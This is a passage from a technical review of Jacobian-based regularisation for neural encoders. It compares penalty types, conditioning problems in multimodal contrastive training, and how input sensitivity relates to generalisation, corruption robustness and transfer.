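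where h_j is the output of unit j, between 0 and 1, and w_j is its weight vector. This costs almost nothing to compute. It also shows that a unit can become insensitive without smaller weights, because the factor in front of ‖w_j‖² is 0.0625 at h_j = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at h_j = 0.99.

Deep networks have no such formula. Hoffman and colleagues solved this in 2019 with random projections. If u is a random vector of length 1 in the m-dimensional output space, then m‖Jᵀu‖² equals ‖J‖_F² on average. One training step with a single projection works as follows:

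1. The encoder computes the embedding z of each image, and the program computes the loss L from the embeddings as usual.
2. For each image, the program draws a random unit vector u with m entries.
3. A backward pass from the number u·z to the pixels gives Jᵀu.
4. The program averages (m/2)‖Jᵀu‖² over the batch to get R.
5. Another backward pass computes the gradient of L + λR with respect to the weights, and the optimiser updates them. This pass also differentiates through the calculation in step 3, so the program has to keep that calculation in memory.

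A single projection gives a very noisy estimate. For the Jacobian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the squared Frobenius norm is 10, but the estimate is 17.7 for u = (0.6, 0.8) and 2.3 for u = (0.8, −0.6). The errors average out over many images and steps. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs by their mean and spread over the batch, so each embedding also depends on the other images in the batch, which complicates step 3.

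The extra differentiation makes training much slower. In tests by Moradi and colleagues with a ResNet-50 on small images, the forward and backward passes together took 0.032 seconds without a gradient penalty and 0.211 seconds with one, 6.6 times as long. They attribute most of the increase to the backward pass, which went from 0.006 to 0.158 seconds. That split is doubtful and the totals are a safer comparison, because an ordinary backward pass usually takes about twice as long as the forward pass, while theirs took less than a quarter as long without the penalty.

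### Which singular values each penalty moves

A Jacobian with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 shows how the penalties differ. In the table, the push on a singular value is the negative of R's derivative with respect to that value, so a negative push makes the value smaller.

| Penalty | R | Push on 3 | Push on 1 | Push on 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | ½(σ₁² + … + σ_r²) | −3 | −1 | −0.2 |
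| Nuclear norm | σ₁ + … + σ_r | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Spectral | ½σ₁² | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-isometry | ¼‖JJᵀ − I‖_F² | −24 | 0 | +0.19 |

The Frobenius penalty reduces every singular value by the same fraction, so on its own it changes neither the condition number nor the Jacobian effective rank (JER). It changes them only in combination with the original loss, which counteracts the shrinkage more in some directions than in others.

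The nuclear norm penalty subtracts the same amount from every singular value, so the small ones reach zero first and the encoder responds to fewer input directions. Computing the penalty directly requires a singular value decomposition. Scarvelis and Solomon avoid this by splitting the network into two consecutive parts and penalising the Frobenius norm of each part's Jacobian.

The spectral penalty acts only on the worst-case direction and needs several rounds of power iteration for each image. The near-isometry penalty is the only one in the table that raises small singular values, so it suits an encoder that should respond about equally to all input changes.

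### Penalising the weights up to the embedding

Yang and colleagues avoid input derivatives altogether. In a fully connected network whose activation function has a slope of at most 1, the Jacobian's spectral norm cannot exceed the product of the layers' spectral norms:

σ₁(J) ≤ σ₁(W₁) σ₁(W₂) … σ₁(W_K)

where W_K is the weight matrix of the layer that outputs the embedding. They replace the product with a sum, which is easier to differentiate:

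R = ½(σ₁(W₁)² + … + σ₁(W_K)²)

The gradient for each layer is σ₁uvᵀ, where σ₁ is the layer's largest singular value and u and v are the corresponding output and input directions. Because weights change slowly, power iteration can continue from the previous directions. One round every 24 weight updates was enough for a ResNet-18, and one every 160 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A convolution is also a linear map, and Fourier transforms give its largest singular value without building the full matrix.

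Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato had proposed the same penalty in 2017, but also applied it to the final classification layer. Yang and colleagues leave that layer out because users replace it after pretraining. Shrinking its weights therefore doesn't help with later tasks, but can account for much of the penalty's effect. On a toy problem with four data points and two weight layers, penalizing both layers shrank the classifier's weights but failed to control the earlier layer. Penalizing only the earlier layer did control it, while the classifier's weights grew.

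They judged robustness by adversarial distance, the length of the smallest input change that altered a correct prediction. Their automated search, which used only the predicted classes, found the following:

- In a network with one hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits, the penalty up to the hidden layer increased the distances more than the penalty on all layers did. Accuracy did not suffer when they trained a new classifier on the frozen hidden layer.
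- In a ResNet-18 trained with labels on CIFAR-10, the two penalties performed about equally well. Most of the gain came from images that had been close to a class boundary.
- In a ResNet-18 trained with Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10, accuracy and average distance improved only slightly, although the most vulnerable images improved more clearly. Yang and colleagues list this small gain as a limitation.
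- In a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with labels and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the penalty increased the distances substantially, while accuracy stayed at about 96% and fell by only 0.2% on average.

When transferred to photographs of dog breeds, flowers and indoor scenes, the models had average distances at least 10% larger and lost at most 2% in accuracy. The best results came from using a penalty only during pretraining. Adding one during fine-tuning usually reduced robustness.

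The penalty's small effect on Barlow Twins may be partly due to its schedule. Yang and colleagues applied it only for the last 100 of 1,000 epochs, compared with the last 40 of 120 on ImageNet. The objectives, datasets and networks also differed, so these experiments do not show that self-supervised encoders are harder to regularise.

It is also unclear how much the penalty reduced the Jacobian. The product of the layers' spectral norms is a loose bound for deep networks. If 49 layers each have a spectral norm of 1.2, the product is about 7,600, even if the network amplifies no input change by more than a factor of 2. The sum of squared norms can also fall without any change to the encoder, because a ReLU network can shrink one layer and enlarge the next to compensate. If two layers have norms 10 and 0.1, rescaling both to 1 lowers the sum from 100.01 to 2.

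Batch normalisation makes this problem worse in ResNets. It cancels any rescaling of the convolution before it, so the network can shrink that convolution's weights and reduce R while the Jacobian stays the same. The penalty may still help by reducing a layer's largest singular value relative to its others, or by changing how training proceeds. Reporting the encoders' spectral norms before and after the penalty would show whether it reduces them.

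### Exploding condition numbers with three kinds of data

Rheude and colleagues found a case in which encoders became too insensitive in some directions and too sensitive in others. They trained three encoders together, each on a different kind of data about the same people. In their UK Biobank experiments, the three kinds were blood proteins, metabolites and health records. The contrastive loss trains the encoders to identify which three inputs come from the same person.

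The experiments used four versions of the loss. The CLIP version compares the embeddings two at a time. Triangle scores all three together by the area they span, and Gram by the volume. Symile multiplies the three coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Most of the encoders were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks of fully connected layers.

With standard MLPs, the largest singular value of the Jacobian generally grew during training, while the smallest collapsed towards zero, so the condition number exploded. One exception was Symile on UK Biobank, which trained fairly stably. The Jacobian of an MLP with ReLU activations is a product

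J = W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D₁ W₁

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The zeros can delete input directions completely, and repeated multiplication by the weights can amplify others.

#### Keeping the gain within a band

To test whether poor conditioning harms training, Rheude and colleagues added a penalty on the gain, the factor by which the encoder stretches a step. If r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest squared gains along 32 random directions at an input, the penalty is

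R = 10 · max(0, 0.25 − r_min)² + max(0, r_max − 25)²

so it is zero when every measured gain lies between 0.5 and 5. It is much stricter about high gains than low ones. A gain of 6 adds (36 − 25)² = 121, while a gain of zero adds only 0.625.

On synthetic data with the Triangle loss, the condition number fluctuated to extreme values without the penalty, and retrieval accuracy stalled. Adding the penalty stabilised the condition number, and accuracy reached its maximum. Rheude and colleagues changed the Jacobian deliberately and kept the contrastive loss the same, so their result suggests that bad conditioning can cause poor retrieval. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation across finished encoders, such as Chung and Kim's.

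However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the condition number. Suppose an encoder has 100 inputs, with 99 singular values of 1 and one of zero. Its condition number is infinite, but a random direction typically has a squared gain of 0.99, so the penalty is zero. The penalty may have worked mainly by stopping gains from growing. Training with only one of its two terms would show whether the collapse or the explosion caused the damage. Rheude and colleagues also retuned the hyperparameters for each setting on this dataset, so the runs may differ in learning rate and weight decay.

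#### Residual paths and LeakyReLU

Computing 32 Jacobian-vector products per input and encoder at every training step is slow, so Rheude and colleagues looked for changes to the network that have a similar effect. One is a residual path, which adds a learned linear map P of the input to the output of the nonlinear network h:

f(x) = Px + h(x), so J = P + J_h

The singular values of J differ from those of P by at most the spectral norm of J_h. If P has singular values between 1 and 2 and J_h has spectral norm 0.5, those of J lie between 0.5 and 2.5, and the condition number is at most 5. Training does not force J_h to stay that small, so the path makes good conditioning easier but does not guarantee it.

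The other change replaces ReLU with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero. The diagonal matrices D then contain α and 1, so they cannot delete a direction. They can still shrink one by a factor of up to 1,000 after three layers if α = 0.1. On synthetic data, larger values of α gave better conditioning and retrieval.

The table shows how often the correct item ranked first, before and after both changes. The last column gives the result for purely linear encoders on UK Biobank.

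| Loss | Synthetic data | UK Biobank | MIMIC-IV hospital data | UK Biobank, linear encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.243 to 0.581 | 0.386 to 0.694 | 0.655 to 0.699 | 0.597 |
| Triangle | 0.609 to 0.995 | 0.543 to 0.743 | 0.623 to 0.709 | 0.744 |
| Gram | 0.486 to 0.997 | 0.150 to 0.629 | 0.628 to 0.609 | 0.612 |
| Symile | 0.331 to 0.539 | 0.627 to 0.727 | 0.687 to 0.713 | 0.311 |

Retrieval improved in every case except Gram on MIMIC-IV, where it fell slightly. It also improved for all four losses in a larger group of 486,400 UK Biobank participants, many of whom had incomplete data.

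Linear encoders beat the standard MLPs with three of the four losses, and with Triangle they matched the improved MLPs. Much of the improved MLPs' gains on UK Biobank could therefore come from giving badly trained MLPs a linear route from input to output. Raising α also makes a network more linear, and at α = 1 it is exactly linear. Symile is the clearest evidence that the nonlinear part matters, since its accuracy was 0.311 with linear encoders and 0.727 with the improved MLPs.

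The gains almost vanished when Rheude and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings to predict deaths. They measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a person who died above one who survived (guessing scores 0.5). On UK Biobank with all three kinds of data, CLIP's score rose from 0.788 to 0.797 and Gram's from 0.774 to 0.796, while Symile's stayed at 0.797. On MIMIC-IV, the largest gain was 0.014, and Gram's score fell slightly again. One likely reason is that a linear classifier can rescale weak directions of the embedding, whereas retrieval uses the embedding as it is. If so, conditioning would matter less for later tasks that involve training a classifier.

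#### How far the result extends

The residual paths and LeakyReLU units affect not only the Jacobian but also the initial function and how easily gradients reach the early layers, so the results in the table do not by themselves show that conditioning was responsible. The direct penalty is better evidence, but Rheude and colleagues demonstrate its effect for only one loss on synthetic data.

Their real datasets all concern health, and most of the encoders are MLPs. One dataset includes chest X-rays, for which they used ResNets, but they removed the skip connections that standard ResNets have from those in the comparison group. CLIP's improvement there, from 0.308 to 0.360, is therefore partly an improvement over a deliberately weakened network.

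Transformers seem less prone to the problem. On a sequence version of the synthetic data, a transformer layer trained successfully with or without a residual path. When Rheude and colleagues replaced its learned attention with a plain average over the sequence, the layer needed the residual path to train. Training failed when the layer had neither averaging nor a residual path.

### Shrinking the scale

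An encoder can often satisfy a Jacobian penalty by making its embeddings smaller, which shrinks all the Jacobian's singular values. A contrastive loss that scales embeddings to unit length does not prevent this. Robustness does not improve, because the distance from an embedding to the class boundary shrinks by the same factor as the Jacobian.

Rifai and colleagues prevented this in the contractive autoencoder by using the transpose of the encoder's weights as the decoder's weights. In a contrastive encoder, one can penalise the Jacobian of the normalised output, (I − zzᵀ)J/‖f‖, which does not change when all embeddings shrink together. But if that output comes after a projection head, the head can reduce the penalty while the encoder stays sensitive to input changes. Applying the penalty to the encoder's own normalised output avoids both problems.

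A change of scale can also make measurements misleading. In *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics*, Osipov (2026) trained autoencoders on simulations of a substance that spreads, drifts and reacts, then trained a second network to predict how the compressed state changes over time. Penalties on the decoder's Jacobian worked as intended. The near-isometry penalty reduced the decoder's gain from 3.38 to 1.00, but the error in the predicted compressed states rose from 1.16 to 4.07.

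Most of this rise reflects a change of scale. A decoder with lower gain needs compressed states that are farther apart to produce the same outputs. Multiplying each error by the gain gives about 3.9 without the penalty and 4.1 with it. But the forecasts also got worse. Their average relative error rose by 0.028 with the near-isometry penalty, and by similar amounts with penalties on gain and curvature. Osipov concludes that smoothing the decoder made the compressed states harder to predict. The larger scale may have contributed, because the prediction networks started from the same initial weights regardless of the scale of the states.

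Only one method improved Osipov's forecasts. It constrained the columns of the first decoder layer's weight matrix to be perpendicular and of length 1. This reduced the average relative error by 0.005, even though the decoder's gain rose to 4.43, so the decoder's local sensitivity was a poor indicator of how useful the compressed states were. These penalties acted on the decoder, and the result may not hold for penalties on an encoder.

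### Flattening directions that a later task needs

A Frobenius penalty gradually removes the encoder's response to any input change when that response does not help reduce the pretraining loss. For a linear encoder with learning rate 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, each training step reduces such a response by 0.001%, so it halves about every 69,000 steps. As the response weakens, noise becomes stronger relative to it. A later classifier can amplify a weak response but cannot recover one that is exactly zero. This can be a problem if a later task depends on details such as small print or the colour of a petal, which people may not know during pretraining.

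Too strong a penalty lowers accuracy even when the task is known. *Teaching the Teacher* (Dhar, Fong and Motani, 2026) trained small networks to predict California house prices and compared a Frobenius penalty on the Jacobian with a penalty on the layers' spectral norms.

| Penalty | λ | Average Jacobian norm | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.9 | 0.771 |
| Jacobian | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.628 |
| Layerwise | 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.645 |
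| Jacobian | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.559 |
| Layerwise | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.555 |
| Jacobian | 1 | 0.14 | 0.425 |
| Layerwise | 1 | 0.05 | 0.278 |

Dhar and colleagues expect the layerwise penalty to be too conservative, because it limits slopes everywhere, including where fitting the data requires a sharp change. The table gives little support for this, since at λ = 0.3 the two kinds of network have similar average slopes and nearly the same accuracy. The value of 34.9 is also suspect, because the Jacobian norm of a network with one output and an activation slope of at most 1 cannot exceed the product of the layers' spectral norms, which Dhar and colleagues report as 12.5.

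The smoother networks were still useful to Dhar and colleagues, who wanted to replace each network with a short mathematical formula that imitates it. Across 20 datasets, choosing a suitable λ raised the formulas' average R² by 0.053 with the Jacobian penalty and by 0.036 with the layerwise one. Whether a penalty helps therefore depends on what the network will be used for, as well as on the network's own accuracy.

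One way to avoid flattening is to pull the Jacobian towards a nonzero target. *Noise & Pattern* (Bauer and Müller, 2025) does this for an autoencoder that removes damage from images of products, so that differences between its input and output reveal the damage. The method adds the same small random noise to the damaged input and the clean target. As in Rafae and Landwehr's analysis, this pulls the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder towards the identity, and it needs no extra derivatives.

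The example images show sharper repairs with the noise than without it. For an encoder with fewer outputs than inputs, the near-isometry penalty sets a comparable target. It still treats all directions equally, so someone who wants an encoder to ignore sensor noise but respond to shape must specify those directions separately.

### Smoothness between training images

A penalty evaluated only at the training images does not control the encoder between them. Take the whole numbers as training inputs again. The function

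f(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π)

has slope zero at every whole number, so the penalty is zero, but it still rises by 1 from each whole number to the next. Its slope reaches 2 halfway between them. Random crops and colour distortions help by giving the penalty new points in every epoch, although all of these still lie near the training images.

Moradi and colleagues' method, dual reconstruction smoothing (DReS), tests the encoder at points between images without computing derivatives. It fits a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through all the images in a batch and runs the encoder on points along it, which are pixel-by-pixel blends of those images. It then fits a second spline through the resulting embeddings and uses it to estimate the embeddings of the original images. Training minimises a weighted average of the usual loss on the true embeddings and the same loss on the estimates.

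If the encoder changes erratically between images, the estimates are poor and the loss is high. Moradi and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error in terms of the second and fourth derivatives of the encoder's output along the curve. DReS therefore mainly discourages rapid changes in slope rather than steep slopes. A training step with DReS took about twice as long as usual, while one with the gradient penalty took 6.6 times as long as usual.

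They added DReS to five self-supervised methods, each with a ResNet-18. The table shows the accuracy of linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | With DReS | CIFAR-100 | With DReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 91.7% | 92.7% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| SimCLR | 90.2% | 91.2% | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| MoCo v2 | 92.6% | 93.3% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| VICReg | 90.1% | 90.5% | 62.2% | 64.9% |
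| Barlow Twins | 89.5% | 89.9% | 65.4% | 66.0% |

All ten comparisons favour DReS, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though most of the gains are around one percentage point or less. Smoothness may not fully explain the gains, because in most of these experiments DReS also has the encoder process at least as many blended images as ordinary ones, and training on blended images is a known way to improve accuracy. Comparing the methods with equal computation and measuring the Jacobian would help separate the two effects.

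### World models and robots

JEPA training does not remove the need for such terms. Some world models, which predict how a robot's surroundings will change after an action, now use LeJEPA's Gaussian target. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) describes one such model and notes that the target constrains only the distribution of the embeddings. The target does not bound the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian or make the encoder preserve distances locally.

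Some recent systems instead constrain the networks that use the embeddings. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) describes a JEPA whose next embedding is z + g(z, u), where z is the current embedding and u the action. After each update, training adjusts the weights of g so that its Lipschitz constant is at most c − 1. The full step then has a Lipschitz constant of at most c, so existing errors grow by at most a factor of c per step. With c = 1.1, an error in the first embedding grows at most 6.7-fold in 20 steps. However, a small change in the observation can still cause a large error in the first embedding.

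*Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (2026) adds a Frobenius penalty to DreamerV3, a world model that learns partly by reconstructing its observations. The penalty applies to the Jacobian of the map that produces the probabilities of the model's internal states. The method estimates this penalty with random vectors in output space, much as Hoffman and colleagues do.

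*RobustVLA* (2025) applies a gradient penalty to robot models that turn images and instructions into actions. It limits how strongly the log-probability of an action depends on the observation s:

R = E[ min( ‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖², G_max ) ]

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a. The cap G_max keeps extreme values from dominating training. But once the squared gradient exceeds the cap, R no longer changes with it, so this formula exerts no pressure at the observations to which the model is most sensitive.

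## Effects on generalisation and transfer

A smaller Jacobian J might help an encoder handle new images from its training source, images degraded by noise or bad weather, or tasks not anticipated during training. The evidence differs for each, and a change that helps with one can harm performance on another.

### New images from the same source

A classifier can fit its training images perfectly and still misclassify new ones. If its output changes little around each training image, it gives a nearby new image the same prediction, which is correct if the new image belongs to the same class. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) used this argument to bound the gap between training and test error in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*.

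Suppose that no change shorter than γ alters the prediction for any training image. The margin-over-slope bound guarantees such a γ, equal to the smallest margin divided by the largest spectral norm near the training images. The Jacobian here is that of the encoder and classifier together. Now divide the data manifold into cells at most γ across. A new image that shares both a cell and a class with a training image gets the right prediction, so errors can occur only where such a training image is missing. A k-dimensional manifold needs about (2C/γ)ᵏ cells, where C describes its size and shape. With K classes and m training images, the gap is, with high probability, at most

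√( 2 ln 2 · K(2C/γ)ᵏ / m )

plus a small term that does not depend on the network.

Halving the spectral norm doubles the guaranteed γ. For k = 10, this makes the bound 32 times smaller, the same reduction as using 1,024 times as many training images. But the bound is far too loose to predict error rates. With ten classes, k = 10 and 2C/γ = 10, the bound falls below 100% only with about 140 billion training images, far more than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

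#### The Jacobian norm as a predictor

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) tested how sensitivity to input changes relates to generalisation in thousands of fully connected networks, including 2,160 that had all reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. They measured sensitivity as the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged over test images. On all four datasets, networks with a smaller norm tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. They also changed one training choice at a time, and found that using correct instead of random labels, data augmentation, ReLU units and small batches each narrowed the gap and lowered the norm. A count of crossings between the network's linear regions did not generally predict the gap when network size varied.

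Part of this correlation may reflect confidence, because the probabilities of a confident prediction barely change with the input even if the class scores change sharply. Novak and colleagues report that the Jacobian of the raw scores, which is closer to an encoder's Jacobian, was less predictive. Some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, so a small norm at one image is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

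*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the result to convolutional networks, where sensitivity to random changes in the input predicted test loss, even when measured before training. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) found that the estimated Lipschitz constant peaks when the network is about large enough to fit the training set, and falls for larger networks. Test error often follows the same pattern.

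The 2023 paper also connects input sensitivity to flatness in weight space. The first layer multiplies the input x by its weights W₁, so a suitable change in W₁ can have the same effect as a small change in x. At each image, the loss gradient with respect to the input is therefore at most ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ times the gradient with respect to W₁. If training ends where the loss is flat in the weights, the loss is also flat in the input. The bound applies only to the input gradient, gJ, and not to the encoder's Jacobian J alone.

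#### Norms of the weights

Measures computed from the weights have done much worse. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared many candidate predictors and found that most based on spectral norms correlated negatively with generalisation. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing useful.

Sokolić and colleagues' analysis shows how loose norm-based measures can be. Suppose a network has ten layers, each with a 100-by-100 weight matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. The product of the layers' spectral norms is 1, but the product of their Frobenius norms is 10 billion.

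Weight norms can also change greatly while accuracy barely changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. With few training images, the path norm was around 100,000 under one optimiser and around 0.1 under another with the same learning rate, but test error barely differed. They also prove that, for networks whose output does not depend on the scale of their weights, two training schedules can produce the same predictions at every step while such measures differ by orders of magnitude. The input Jacobian is the same for both schedules because it depends only on the function the network computes.

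### A bound for contrastive encoders

A contrastive loss trains an encoder to give views of one photograph similar embeddings, but a classifier needs photographs of different dogs to have similar embeddings. Huang, Yi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* how a contrastive loss can achieve this too. Crops of two dog photographs may show nearly identical heads. If the encoder gives these crops similar embeddings, and each photograph's embedding is close to those of its own crops, then the two photographs' embeddings must also be close.

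Their bound has three ingredients:

- **Alignment.** For all but a fraction R of images, the embeddings of any two views of the image are at most ε apart.
- **Concentration of augmented data.** At least a fraction σ of each class forms a main part, in which any two images have some pair of views at most δ apart in pixel space.
- **Separation of class centres.** The average embeddings μ_k of the classes must point in sufficiently different directions.

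The encoder's Lipschitz constant L links pixels to embeddings. If the nearest views of two images are δ apart, their embeddings are at most Lδ apart. Each image's own embedding is within ε of the embedding of its view, so the two images' embeddings are at most Lδ + 2ε apart. For embeddings of length 1, the theorem combines these quantities into

ρ = 2(1 − σ) + R/p + σ(Lδ + 2ε)

where p is the share of the data in the smallest class. Let Δ be 1 minus the smallest squared length of any class centre. If every two centres satisfy

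μ_k·μ_l < 1 − ρ − √(2ρ) − Δ/2

then a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest centre has an error rate of at most (1 − σ) + R.

The table shows how the requirement on the centres changes with L for ten equally common classes, with σ = 0.99, R = 0.001, ε = δ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.04.

| L | Lδ + 2ε | ρ | Centres' dot products must be below | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 1.1% |
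| 10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1.1% |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | −0.20 | none |

The guarantee disappears at L = 30 because ten vectors of length at most 1 cannot all have dot products below −1/9 with one another.

L also affects R, which the example held fixed. The loss measures the average distance between views, but R counts every image that has even one pair of views far apart. If a smooth encoder places one view far from another view of the same image, it also misplaces views with similar augmentation settings, and together they raise the average. A steeper encoder can misplace a view while misplacing fewer of these neighbours. If the augmentation has four continuous settings, doubling L can multiply the theorem's upper bound on R by 256.

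InfoNCE does not keep the encoder's Lipschitz constant L small, so the theorem has to assume that L is small. Small, rapid fluctuations in the encoder's output as the input changes can make L large enough to remove the theorem's guarantee without making the encoder any worse at classification. The proof needs only that near-identical views from the same class have similar embeddings, which is a much weaker condition than a Lipschitz bound over all inputs.

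Huang and colleagues tested the role of concentration, but not of L. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with five augmentations, then removed them one after another. Accuracy fell from 89.8% with all five to 88.5% without flips, 83.5% after they also removed colour distortion, and 63.2% after they also removed random greyscale conversion. They explain that colour changes bring views of different animals of the same class closer together. Chen and colleagues' explanation, that colour distortion stops the network from matching crops by colour, would also account for the drop. Huang and colleagues also compared ten pairs of augmentations, which gave more specific support for their explanation. Cropping with colour distortion had both the sharpest concentration and the lowest error.

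#### Recent results without input smoothness

Some newer bounds avoid L. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, define the discrepancy of an encoder as the average distance between two points: the mean embedding of an image's positive partners and the mean embedding of the image's class. They prove that a certain classification loss is at most

contrastive loss + η × discrepancy

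where η measures how strongly the contrastive loss responds to changes in the positive's embedding. With finite training data, the bound gains a term for sampling error. It requires no smoothness in the input, but computing the discrepancy requires class labels.

Bounding the discrepancy without labels requires assumptions about the data or the encoder, and these can make the bound depend on L again. Under assumptions like those of Huang and colleagues, the discrepancy is at most σ²(Lδ + 2ε) + 2(1 − σ²) for embeddings of length 1. With the values in the table, and every image well aligned, this bound is 0.07 for L = 1, 0.16 for L = 10 and 0.35 for L = 30. Wang and colleagues also show that the discrepancy term is necessary, by constructing an encoder whose contrastive loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum but whose class centres all lie at the origin, so that a classifier built from the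 centres performs no better than chance.

Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, studies how well embeddings find similar items in new data. The paper's generalisation bound assumes that an embedding changes smoothly with the network's weights, not with its input. Its penalty for overfitting levels off as the number of negatives grows, whereas some earlier bounds kept growing. The penalty is proportional to the square root of the ratio of weights to training examples. For 11 million weights and 50,000 examples, that square root is about 15, and Whiteley warns that the bound may therefore be vacuous for large networks. The paper also shows that the gap between InfoNCE and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/M for M negatives, which improves on the 1/√M rate given by Wang and Isola.

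A generalisation bound for InfoNCE can be proved without assuming that the encoder is smooth. But none of these bounds is tight enough to show that a given pretrained encoder generalises because its Jacobian is small.

### Corrupted and shifted images

An encoder's robustness to noise, blur or snow can differ greatly from its robustness to adversarial attacks, because only attacks are chosen to do as much damage as possible. An attacker can easily exploit an encoder that is very sensitive to input changes in one direction, but weak random noise may move its embedding no further than that of an encoder whose sensitivity is spread evenly across directions.

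Corruptions are also much larger than typical attacks. If colour values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a 224 × 224 colour image a Euclidean distance of about 39, compared with at most 1.52 for an attack that changes each value by no more than 1/255. The Jacobian at the clean image may be a poor guide to how the encoder responds to such a large change.

A network's sensitivity on clean images gives some indication of how well it will perform on corrupted ones. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained many networks of three convolutional types on CIFAR-10, varying settings such as the learning rate and weight decay. They computed each measure from the original training data, used it to select a network, and tested how much accuracy that network lost on corrupted images. Measures based on input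 gradients and on sharpness in weight space were among the best single measures for selecting a network.

The ranking depended on the type of network, and a measure that predicted errors on clean test images did not reliably predict errors on corrupted ones. Nakai and colleagues call the selection results exploratory, partly because they had not decided in advance how well a network must fit the training data to be included. They also aimed to predict the gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on corrupted images, which can shrink because a network fits the training data less well.

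*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) notes that research on large pretrained encoders has covered attacks much more than ordinary image damage. Existing studies suggest that the loss alone does not determine robustness. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, which all learned by matching images with text, in six practical domains. CLIP was the most robust on average, but SigLIP lost a smaller share of its clean accuracy in medical diagnosis and manufacturing. ALIGN was the most accurate at recognising people in clean images, but even slight noise reduced its accuracy almost to chance. The three models differ in their data and architecture as well as in the details of their losses.

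Even among CLIP models, the type of encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur in a comparison of 84 models by Tu and colleagues, cited in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The paper also cites a finding by Bao and colleagues that CLIP's embeddings move closer together as corruption gets worse, both within and between classes. A small Jacobian would not prevent this failure. An encoder that maps all badly blurred images to nearly the same place is very stable around those images, but a classifier cannot tell them apart.

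A system can also seem robust because it makes little use of what its encoder detects. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images and found them fairly robust to many corruptions, though less so to noise, blur and snow. The effects of corruption were less visible in the models' answers than in their internal representations. The paper connects this to its finding that the models don't use much of the visual information in their answers, even for clean images.

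### Tasks unknown during training

Alignment makes an encoder less sensitive to whatever the augmentations change, which may be information a later task needs. Suppose two species of flower differ only in hue, and the augmentation replaces the hue of every view with a random one. Views of the two species then look the same, so a perfectly aligned encoder must give both species the same embedding, and no classifier trained on that embedding can do better than guessing. If the augmentation shifts hue by less than the difference between the species, their views remain distinct and an encoder can distinguish them.

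Huang and colleagues' theorem does not cover the case of the flowers, because it assumes that images of different classes never produce the same view. Whether this assumption holds depends on the later task as well as on the augmentation. Randomising colours satisfies it if the task is to tell flowers from dogs, but not if the task is to tell red flowers from yellow ones of the same shape. The large benefit of colour changes on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of their effect on tasks that depend on colour. *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (2025) drops the assumption and allows the two views in a positive pair to belong to different classes. Its bound on the later classification loss contains variances of the embeddings instead of a Lipschitz constant.

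Chen and colleagues measured this loss of information after adding rotation to the augmentations. The projection head's output kept almost no information about an image's rotation, while the encoder's output kept much of it. Discarding the head after training therefore partly protects later tasks, but the encoder may still lose details they need.

#### Transfer of robust encoders

Less sensitive encoders can also transfer better to new tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that adversarially trained classifiers often outperformed ordinary classifiers when transferred to other datasets, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. One possible reason is that adversarial training makes a network respond less to faint pixel patterns that help only on ImageNet. Adversarial training also changes much else that a network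 learns, so the result does not show that the smaller Jacobian caused the improvement.

Robust versions of CLIP have not shown the same general benefit, since they lost much of their zero-shot accuracy on car models, flowers and satellite images. Zero-shot classification uses the embeddings as they are, whereas Salman and colleagues trained a new classifier, or the whole network, on each new dataset, which can amplify a weak but useful response.

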